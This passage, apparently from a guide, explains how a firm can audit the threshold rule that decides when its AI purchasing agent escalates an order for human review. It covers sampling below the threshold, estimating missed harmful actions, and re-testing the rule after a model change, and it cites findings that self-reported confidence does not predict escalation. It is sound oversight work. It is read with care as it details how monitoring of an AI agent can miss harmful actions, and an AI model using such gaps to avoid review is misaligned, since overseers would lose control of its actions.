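Sampling more heavily just below the threshold works better. In the log, 100 of the unreviewed actions have a total of 3, and three of those are harmful. The firm could check 50 of those 100 and 50 of the 820 with lower totals. It would then have about an 88% chance of finding at least one of the three harmful actions. To estimate the total number of misses, the firm should count each harmful action found in the upper group as 2, because it checked half of that group. Each one found in the lower group counts as 16.4, because it checked 50 of 820. The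 estimate for the lower group will be very rough at first, so the firm should keep sampling it and pool the results over several months.

The firm should use the audit's findings to decide which part of the rule to change. If the misses have totals of 3 and nothing else in common, the firm can lower the threshold. If they share one feature, such as a supplier that never gives refunds, a new hard trigger for that feature will add fewer reviews than a lower threshold would. If the scores were wrong, changing the threshold won't help.

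The firm needs to check the rule again when it changes models. If the old model gave the coffee order 1 for uncertainty and the new one gives it 0, the total drops to 3 and the agent will no longer ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that a model's estimate of its own accuracy didn't predict how readily it escalated. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, was overconfident but still escalated most of the time. The firm can keep a few hundred old actions, including every harmful one, and have the new model score them before it places any orders.
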